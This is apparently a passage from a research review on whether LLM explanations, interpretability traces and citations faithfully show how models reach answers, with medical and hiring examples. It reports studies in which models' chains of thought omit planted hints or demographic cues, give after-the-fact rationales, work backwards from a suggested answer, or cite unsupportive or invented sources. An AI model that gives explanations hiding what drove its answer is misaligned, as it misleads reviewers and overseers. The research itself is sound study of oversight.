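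The model can also read the original question as it answers, so it can take the answer directly from there. Barez and colleagues imagine adding the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" to the question. The model may write the same steps as before and finish with 32, without mentioning the line it copied.

An unmentioned factor can also affect the output by changing what the model writes in its chain of thought. Suppose an applicant's name makes the model more likely to write about her employment gap than about her eight years in payroll. The chain of thought then leads to a low rank, and every sentence in it may be true, but it omits the name's influence on which facts the model wrote about.

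A model's written reasoning sometimes contains a mistake that doesn't affect its answer. For example, a model may write that a triangle's third side is 16 cm but then use the correct length, 13 cm, to calculate the perimeter. Its correct answer can't have come from the steps as written. A careful reader can spot that mismatch, but not a shortcut that the text doesn't mention. Researchers who look inside models have found such shortcuts.

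Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful if the answer depends on its steps, nothing decisive is missing, and the reasoning is sound. It need not list every calculation. The soundness condition is debatable, as they partly concede, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain bad reasoning. They also used an LLM to classify 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. By its count, 217 relied on the text as an account of what the model had computed, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

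Many reviewers never see the chain of thought. According to a survey of vendors' documentation in *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives its customers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic's software can return the full text, a model-written summary, or nothing, and the default varies by model. The recruiter's product may therefore show him only the final paragraph, even if the LLM wrote several pages before it.

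### Planted hints

Normally nobody knows what determined an LLM's answer, so the reasons it gives can't be checked against the reasons it used. Researchers can get around this by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

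Turpin and colleagues popularised the method in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. As Barez and colleagues recount, Turpin's team showed the models worked examples in which the right answer always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for the real question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought contained arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

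Those models are long out of date, and this particular trick works much less well on newer ones. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with questions from a US medical licensing exam. The position of the right answer in the examples made almost no difference.

More direct hints can also change a model's answer without appearing in its stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. They gave the models six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion or an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

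In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 general and scientific questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with model size.

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers word the hints and count the mentions. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure, probably in part because his hints were blunter. His overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same responses when he replaced his main judge, an LLM that read each chain of thought, with a keyword search backed by three other LLMs. So a hospital can learn very little from a single faithfulness percentage that a vendor advertises for its model.

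How often the models acknowledged a hint depended on its type. They acknowledged a stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, a Stanford professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that they had previously chosen the answer themselves in only 35.5%. Hospitals and personnel departments are more likely to give a model hints that resemble the professor's opinion, such as a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis or a hiring manager's note that one applicant "looks strong".

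Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer shown to the user. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. A reviewer who sees only the final answer can therefore miss a factor that appears in the chain of thought.

Afolabi and colleagues ran a medical version of the test with 100 exam questions, adding a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The three models chose that option between 74% and 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its responses, while GPT-5 and Gemini almost never did. Claude still followed the wrong hint 80% of the time, so its openness about the hint did not prevent wrong answers. The test is harsh because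 a model may treat a flat statement of the correct answer as an instruction, but notes in a patient's record can also state wrong information as fact.

### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test does not distinguish a false explanation from an incomplete one. A short text cannot report everything in a long calculation, so a chain of thought may omit the hint and still describe steps the model used.

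The researchers tested three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At least 80% of the chains of thought were unfaithful by the hint test. The researchers then replaced each of these chains with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so those chains had contributed to the answer. They also found that a hint could affect the answer partly through a chain of thought that never mentioned it, as the applicant's name does in the example above.

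They also asked each question many times. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two had less than a 50% chance. For hints in the formatting, extra attempts made little difference.

This is a good reason not to dismiss chains of thought as uninformative. It helps the recruiter less, because he gets only one response, and that response still omits a factor that would have appeared in one of 15 others.

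### Removing facts from the question

A model can also have the opposite fault and cite something in its explanation that had no effect on its answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested for both faults in *Walk the Talk?* by comparing how much each fact in a question changed the answer with how often the explanations cited it.

In one example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time and cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the applicants' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the other applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time and gave the same kinds of reasons. None of its explanations in either case mentioned gender.

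For medicine, the researchers took 30 exam questions that describe a patient. A second LLM listed the facts in each question and wrote versions of the question that each left out one fact. The researchers collected 50 responses to every version because an LLM can answer the same question differently. They scored each model by the correlation between a fact's effect on the model's answers and how often its explanations cited that fact. A score of 1 means the two match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

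GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores are very uncertain because there were so few questions, and Claude's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59. The models date from before 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still one of the most careful available.

In one question, a 19-year-old collapses at cheerleading practice. Her blood pressure and pulse are low, she insists that she is fat, and she refuses fluids and meals. The task is to identify the best long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival, when she was alert and oriented, affected Claude's answer most, but its explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had much smaller effects. Mental state may be a sound consideration when choosing between outpatient therapy and hospital admission. Unfaithful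 explanations can therefore hide reasons a doctor might have agreed with, as well as prejudices and shortcuts.

Afolabi and colleagues used a simpler version on their three newer models. Each model gave up to five reasons and copied the words in the question that each reason relied on. The researchers blanked out these passages one at a time and asked the question again after each removal. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

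They add that the removals rescued wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and take this as likely evidence that the reasons came after the fact. But GPT-5 had got only 8 of the 100 questions wrong, so its rescue rate rests on very few cases. Overall accuracy also fell slightly in all three models, so the removals spoiled more answers than they rescued. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to assess clinical reasoning, also points out that the experiment was small and used only multiple-choice questions.

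### Six models and 150 exam questions

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 medical exam questions to six models: GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma, OpenBioLLM, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-4.7-Flash and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1. For each question, the model chose an answer and named the clinical concepts behind it. The researchers then removed one concept at a time from the question, asked again, and counted the concept as causal if the answer changed.

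By this count, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary for the answer, though the averages in the paper's tables come to about 25%. MiniMax scored lowest at 13% and DeepSeek highest at 33%. The figure was 21.2% for correct answers, compared with 39.8% for wrong ones. Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox and suggest that models reach many right answers by shortcuts and then add plausible clinical language.

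Models also gave different reasons for the same answers. On average, pairs of the six models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. MiniMax and MedGemma chose the same answer 94% of the time, again with a 9% overlap in concepts. Bolla and colleagues conclude that a second model's agreement is weak confirmation, and that clinicians should treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis about its reasoning.

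Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. Asked what further tests would most likely show, GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone. That fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can affect the face, the heart and the glands that make this hormone. The model cited five concepts:

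| Cited concept | Answer after removal | The study's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged | Unused |
| Heart defect | Changed | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed | Causal |

Three of the five changed the answer, so the explanation scored 60%. The verdict on the mother's substance use is probably fair, since her substance use does not point towards DiGeorge syndrome, but the other verdicts are harder to accept.

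### What the removals measured

The model may well have used the baby's small jaw and cleft palate. Both fit DiGeorge syndrome, but so does the heart defect, which was still in the question when the researchers removed the facial features. Removing one fact at a time shows whether the answer needed that fact, but it can't rule out that the fact contributed.

Suppose a man has crushing chest pain, a heart tracing typical of a heart attack, and raised troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Any two of these findings still suggest a heart attack without the third. A model or a cardiologist that relied on all three would therefore score zero.

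This could explain much of the correctness paradox. Models tend to get a question right when several clues support the same answer, so no single clue is necessary. When the evidence is thin or conflicting, they tend to get it wrong, and a small change can alter the answer. The study's other results fit this explanation. Of the concepts MiniMax cited, 3.5% were necessary on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. In all six models, the more consistently a model answered a question, the fewer of its concepts appeared necessary.

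That last pattern also suggests that chance played a part. If a model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another, its answer may change on the second attempt no matter what the researchers remove. Asking the unchanged question again would control for this, but Bolla and colleagues report no such control for this test.

They did run every question ten times in a separate test, and OpenBioLLM gave its usual answer in only 73% of those runs. If its answers varied as much during the removals, asking again without removing anything would have changed at least 27% of them. Removing a concept changed 28%, so that result could be entirely noise. Chance explains much less of the 23% of answers that changed for MedGemma, because it gave its usual answer in 96% of the repeated runs.

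Another problem with the newborn case is that the question, as printed in the paper, never mentions DiGeorge syndrome or underactive parathyroid glands. The first is the diagnosis the model inferred, and the second is close to a restatement of the answer it chose. The researchers say they removed each concept's explicit mention from the question, but these two had none. Either they changed nothing and the answer flipped by chance, or they removed something else, such as the signs that suggest the syndrome. Without these two concepts, the explanation scores one out of three. In other cases, an inferred concept could wrongly be scored as unused because there was nothing to delete.

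The 9% overlap between different models' lists of concepts is about the same as the overlap between one model's own lists. When a single model answered the same question ten times, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 13%, although the wording of its reasoning was broadly similar each time. The overlap may be low partly because the researchers' software counted different names for the same thing, such as "hypotension" and "low blood pressure", as different concepts.

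Most of the six models are also small or old. OpenBioLLM has 8 billion parameters and MedGemma 27 billion, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. Afolabi and colleagues tested much stronger models, but even those date from 2025. Later models may give fuller or sparser reasons. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

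So the 23.3% figure does not show that models ignored the other three quarters of their reasons. Testing that would mean removing several cited facts together, as both research teams recommend, or keeping only the cited facts and checking whether the answer stays the same. The study does support the narrower conclusion that removing a cited reason usually leaves the answer unchanged. If the recruiter discovers that the employment gap is a typing error, he therefore cannot assume that the applicant would have ranked higher without it.

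Omissions are stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than cited facts whose removal doesn't change the answer, because those facts may still have contributed. If changing a fact reliably changes the answer and the explanation never mentions it, the explanation has left out something that mattered.

### Reasons for hiring decisions

Tests on hiring are easier to interpret because they mostly look for factors that affected the decision but are missing from the stated reasons. In the test by Arcuschin and colleagues, cues to gender or ethnicity affected interview offers but seldom appeared among the reasons.

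Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had already found larger shifts on some of the same résumés. With short, simple prompts that told the models not to discriminate, they found little difference between groups. They then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White and female over male candidates, even though the prompts still told the models not to discriminate. The justifications in the chains of thought sounded neutral throughout.

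Removing names did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés saying that the applicant belonged to an alumni network at either a historically Black college or a mostly White one, and this was enough to bias the models' decisions. To a recruiter, the line would look like any other detail.

Some models do mention such cues. GPT-4.1 mentioned one concept related to race in 6% of its ordinary responses, and Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. But Arcuschin and colleagues counted a remark as a mention even if it dismissed the cue. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. A recruiter can't assume such a remark is true, because it needs testing as much as any other stated reason.

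The evidence conflicts on whether asking a model for reasons makes its decisions fairer. Karvonen and Marks found smaller biases when the model wrote a chain of thought first. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that asking for explanations may instead amplify bias. They tested 18 LLMs on anonymous résumés from Singapore that differed only in details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The models favoured details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men, so even the direction of the bias depends on the setting. An employer would have to test its own system on applicants like its own, with and without asking for reasons.

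### What a reviewer can check

One advantage of stated reasons over a heat map or a SHAP score is that they make claims about the case in words a reviewer can check. If an LLM recommends blood cultures because a patient's blood pressure has fallen from 118 to 92 since noon, the doctor can check those figures in the chart. Such a fall is a reason to take cultures whether or not it influenced the model, and if the figures are wrong, the doctor has found a mistake that a bare recommendation would have hidden.

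She can judge the argument in the same way, by asking whether a fall of that size matters in a patient who has just had a painkiller that lowers blood pressure. She is then treating the paragraph as a colleague's case for a decision and judging it on its merits. Barez and colleagues likewise want people to keep using chains of thought to communicate and to monitor models, as long as nobody treats them as sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer.

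Such checks only cover what the text contains. The doctor can confirm every figure in the paragraph and still not learn that the model's answer depended on a note from the previous shift. To find facts the paragraph leaves out, she needs to read the record herself, ideally before the paragraph draws her attention elsewhere.

The recruiter has 180 paragraphs, so unlike the doctor with one patient in front of her, he can look for the kind of inconsistency that Arcuschin and colleagues found between two loan decisions. He can search the CVs for other long gaps in employment and see where those applicants ranked and what the model wrote about them. If a man in 9th place was out of work for three years and this is described in his paragraph as a career break, an employment gap alone does not explain why the woman is in 34th.

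## Can a model's internal computation be read for a single case?

The recruiter can compare only what the LLM wrote about different applicants. Someone with access to the model itself could record its activations, the intermediate results it computed while ranking the applicant in 34th place. These reflect everything that influenced the ranking, including factors missing from the stated reasons. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to translate activations into concepts and trace how those concepts led to the answer.

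### From activations to features

An LLM processes each word in a series of steps called layers, each of which computes thousands of numbers called activations. Most activations respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has activations, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It approximates a list of activations, h, as a sum:

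h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activations called a feature, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. Training adjusts the patterns until the sum comes close to h with nearly all the z's at zero. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The autoencoder described each list of 4,096 activations using about 256 of its 16,384 features.

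The autoencoder learns features without being given a list of concepts to find. To label a feature, a person or another LLM reads the passages in which it is most active and writes down what they have in common.

An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored in 2024, imitates a step of the calculation by using the activations that enter part of a layer to predict those that come out, again with only a few features at a time. Researchers can then follow how one feature affects the next.

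### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combined transcoders into a replacement model, which approximates an LLM using features that people can label. The transcoders replace only the layers that process the information at each word. The replacement model copies its attention, which moves information between words, from the original model's run on the same text.

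They used the replacement to draw an attribution graph, which traces how the model arrived at a single output word. The graph starts from the words of the prompt and runs through the active features to the output. Each connection's value is the strength of the first feature multiplied by the connection's weight. If a "pregnancy" feature had a strength of 4 and its connection to a "preeclampsia" feature had a weight of 0.5, it would contribute 2. The contributions to a feature, some of them negative, add up to the number that determines whether it becomes active.

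Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Software removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. A researcher then groups related features by hand to make a diagram a person can follow.

### What an intervention adds

A feature may be active whenever a model gives a certain answer, yet not contribute to that answer. The graph also describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, researchers change a feature inside the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

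In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation behind individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the graph of its computation ran through features for Texas. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

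Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, studied two of Google's open Gemma 2 models on clinical text. They found a feature that was active on mentions of Black patients and also on cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. This showed an association inside the model but not an effect on its output. To test for an effect, they artificially raised the feature while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race as a factor.

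This shows that the feature can change the answer, but not how much race affects the models' ordinary outputs, because the researchers chose how far to raise the feature. Switching it off to remove bias worked fairly well for invented patient stories but not reliably for realistic clinical tasks.

### A diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short case about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain under the right ribs, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked it which one other symptom to check for. The model chose visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that raises blood pressure.

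The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active before the model answered. In the graph, the symptoms fed into these features, which fed into features for visual problems and for protein in the urine, another sign of the condition. Features for an alternative diagnosis, gallbladder and bile duct disease, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the alternative diagnosis.

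The model then named preeclampsia in its written rationale, so in this case the stated reason agreed with the trace. The trace also showed that pregnancy contributed by far the most, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. A doctor who saw this could ask whether the model had given the pain and the liver results enough weight.

Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a textbook case, but another of their cases was less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. The swollen ankles and breathlessness contributed to the model's features for heart failure, but the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to its features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two diagnoses against each other.

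*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that the preeclampsia graph can justify "local" trust in the model, meaning trust for this type of diagnosis in this type of case. One graph of one prompt seems too little evidence for that. The model might use different internal steps for another patient with preeclampsia, and only tracing its computation for many such patients would show how often that happens.

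### The sum 36 + 59

In the addition example, the model's stated reasons don't match the trace. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model for 36 + 59 and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out that the last digit was 5, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Combining the two results gives 95.

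When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is a correct way to add. The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned to explain by imitating what people write about sums.

Tracing can also show directly that a hint influenced a model's answer, which tests with planted hints have to infer from changed answers. In an example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a hard maths problem came with a suggested answer, and the trace showed the model working backwards from that answer to find an intermediate step that would lead to it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds on this idea by tracing selected steps of a chain of thought and looking for mismatches between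 the trace and the text.

### How much the graphs leave out

In these examples, the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the loss comes from the replacement model. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, so it missed roughly a fifth of the signal it was supposed to imitate. The researchers fill such gaps with "error nodes", which make the graph's output match the original model's but have no interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues found that, without error nodes, the replacement for a smaller research model produced the same next word as the original in only half of the tests. In a representative graph with error nodes, 61% to 80% of the influence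 on the output came through features, depending on how strictly they counted.

Because the attention is copied, the graph can also omit part of how the model reached its answer. In one example, the model answered B to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that it chose B because B was the label of the correct option, but not how it had identified 1945 as correct. Ranking a list of applicants may well pose the same problem, since the model has to compare information from many places in the text.

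The graphs also normally show only active features, so they leave out features that have been suppressed. Sometimes a model gives an answer because one feature has suppressed another that represents being unable to answer. A doctor who wanted to know why a model had not raised a diagnosis would need to know about the features missing from the graph.

Reading a graph is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and that checking it can take longer. Anthropic says the work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph covers one output word, so tracing just the rank of each of the recruiter's 180 applicants would take an expert 180 to 360 hours, even if the CVs were as short as the prompts in these experiments.

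### Radiology and other medical models

Most medical work with these tools stops at finding and labelling features. Bouzid and colleagues had an LLM label nearly all of the 16,384 features they found in MAIRA-2, then tested how well each label predicted when its feature would be active. Only 288 labels (1.8%) did well, including ones for chest tubes and an abnormal aorta. Another 46% did worse than guessing. The LLM saw only text, not the X-rays, so it may have mislabelled some features that do have a clear meaning.

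Across the features researchers tested in MAIRA-2, interventions produced more unrelated changes than intended ones. In one report, strengthening a feature labelled as notifying a doctor by telephone added a mention of a collapsed lung. A clinician who adjusted such a feature to see what the model would do could easily misread the result.

Labels made for general text can also be wrong for hospital records. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active in their records on heart valve replacements. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues had an AI judge check the labels of the 100 clearest features in each of two models that process CT and MRI scans. The judge picked the right label out of five for 70 features in one model and 83 in the other. The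 scans showed only normal anatomy, and the researchers list expert evaluation as a next step.

In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained the network most similar to the doctor's sepsis model, using the diagnoses of 502,383 people in the UK Biobank. They catalogued 7,712 features and found that some reflected how staff record diagnoses rather than the patients' health. A feature for acid reflux can also appear to concern gastritis only because the two often occur together, so they compared each feature's context with what its diagnoses alone would predict.

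Developers have used features more directly. Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, switched off features one at a time in three models that write chest X-ray reports and counted how the errors changed. They then suppressed the harmful features and strengthened the helpful ones. A combined quality score rose by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% from each model's starting score. Software scored the reports, and no radiologist compared them. The helpful features overlapped strongly between models but the harmful ones did not, so a hospital that changed models would need a new list of features to suppress.

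None of these studies tested whether clinicians judge outputs better when they can see features or traces. Antal and colleagues say their comparisons do not establish that clinical readers would find features more useful than importance scores or a simple clinical summary. A trace could in principle show a doctor that a patient's race had affected a risk estimate, which the doctor could not tell from the estimate or the stated reasons. No trial has yet tested this use.

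### Automation and cost

The expert time needed is already falling. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had an LLM label and group the features in a graph for about $0.05 to $0.60. The LLM found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. They then ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, and a second LLM picked ten graphs for people to examine. Two proved interesting. The traced model, Gemma-2-2B, is very small, and on arithmetic the labels were too coarse to recover the known method. The price also excludes training the transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as a significant up-front cost.

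In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the description of whole graphs and used this approach on a model with 8 billion parameters to find features behind a response that gave harmful advice. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends circuit tracing to models that accept images, which radiology would need, but human experts still work out the final diagram.

### Which obstacles could last

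The time and labelling required are engineering problems, and the gaps in accounting for attention and suppressed features may be too. Ameisen and colleagues suggest ways to address both gaps, but none is ready for routine use.

Whether a hospital can trace a model's computation depends mainly on the vendor. Tracing requires the model's parameters and activations, and a hospital that buys answers from a closed model doesn't receive these. The open-source Circuit Tracer library first supported two models of about 1 and 2 billion parameters and later added one of 4 billion, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. A vendor could trace its own model and share the result, but the hospital would have to trust the vendor's choice of what to show.

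The approximation may be harder to overcome. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* took the type of transcoder that Anthropic used and tested it on a small logic model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps, which gave the right output but hid the steps in between. Training encouraged this by penalising the use of many features, and the same penalty makes the graphs readable. If this had happened in the preeclampsia case, it would have hidden the diagnosis, which was an intermediate step. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary.

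There may also be no single correct set of features. Antal and colleagues' autoencoders reproduced over 99.7% of the variation in their model's activations. But when they trained autoencoders on the same model three times, only 53% of the features appeared in at least two of the three sets.

Feature labels will probably always need checking, because each one summarises a limited set of examples. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled some features even for addition, where they could later test them on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a patient can present with sepsis to test labels against.

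Lindsey and colleagues suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe a model's mechanisms faithfully. If so, any version short enough for a doctor to read during a shift will omit most of the calculation. An LLM could read the full graph and summarise it for her, but she would need evidence that the summary was faithful.

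## Can sources and confidence figures help a reviewer check an output?

To judge whether her patient has sepsis, the doctor needs evidence such as his blood cultures, the trend in his blood pressure or a guideline on fever after bowel surgery. Even a perfect account of how the sepsis model arrived at 40% would not tell her whether he has it. Some AI systems supply evidence with an output, and others supply a confidence figure, which can help when nobody can check the output in time.

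### Explanations that let a person check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. One of its examples is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. It doesn't matter how the AI found the path, so Fok and Weld hold that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the person check the answer.

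Even in a maze, some claims are harder to check than others. A drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove there is no way through. If the AI claims that one of three exits is the nearest, the person needs to see the shortest path to each. The recruiter has a similar problem, because even an accurate paragraph about the applicant in 34th place can't show that 33 others are better.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 experiments by whether the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The team did better in all five experiments where the explanation allowed verification. In 21 of the other 24, the team did not do better, and in the remaining three it did better with or without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the tasks in those five experiments were mazes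 and questions with known answers. They accept that many real decisions depend partly on chance, which limits what anyone can verify in advance.

Guideline passages, lab results and the facts in an LLM's stated reasons are about the case, while a bar chart of importance scores is about the model and so rarely lets a reviewer do this kind of check.

### How a citation gets into an answer

An LLM without a search tool writes references by predicting text that looks like a reference. Most clinical tools now search for sources before they write, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual setup. Software splits guidelines and articles into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers. It then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question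 and gives them to the LLM, which can cite the passage that each sentence of its answer is based on.

Other systems write the answer first and then search for passages that match it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such citations unfaithful by design, because the step that adds them has no effect on the answer.

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't support the sentence, or supports the sentence but had nothing to do with how the model produced it.

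### Sources that do not exist

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) reports a test of 300 references written in March 2026 by three LLMs with web search switched off. Each model wrote ten references on each of ten topics in neurological intensive care, and two specialists looked up all 300. They found that 85 (28.3%) were invented and another 80 contained errors, such as a wrong author or year. The share of invented references ranged from 8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 50% for Grok-4. More than half of the invented references lacked an identifier such as a DOI, but so did about a quarter of the real ones.

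Searching for sources before answering nearly eliminates invented citations. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a search-based tool for clinicians, gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed none as invented, but did not test whether the sources supported the tool's claims.

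### Sources that do not support the sentence

A real reference can still be irrelevant. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a test in which three LLMs had to support every clinical claim with an entry from PubMed, an index of medical papers. Claude Opus 4.6 cited 577 different entries, but only 15.3% were clinically relevant, and 78.9% came from unrelated fields. The other two models did worse. A doctor who checks only that an entry exists would accept most of these citations.

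In 2025, Wu and colleagues used an LLM to check medical answers against the web pages they cited. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least half of the responses in that study were not fully supported by their sources.

More recent tests still find many statements that no cited source supports. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and studied the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the search results. They estimate that the cited page supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages gave that advice. AI Overviews are a consumer product, so clinical tools may do better.

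In the same study, overviews whose statements matched their sources better were no more accurate when judged by physicians' criteria. A source can be wrong or out of date, and an answer can be right even with a poor citation. A reviewer who checks a citation therefore learns only whether the source supports the sentence.

Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter form of citation, in which the model copies the words that support each claim. They gave 14 LLMs sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, along with 222 synthetic clinical questions. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and an LLM judged whether the quotations alone supported the claim. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of all claims that passed each check. For the last column, the researchers looked for better quotations in the sections that the model had read.

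| Model | Has a genuine quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

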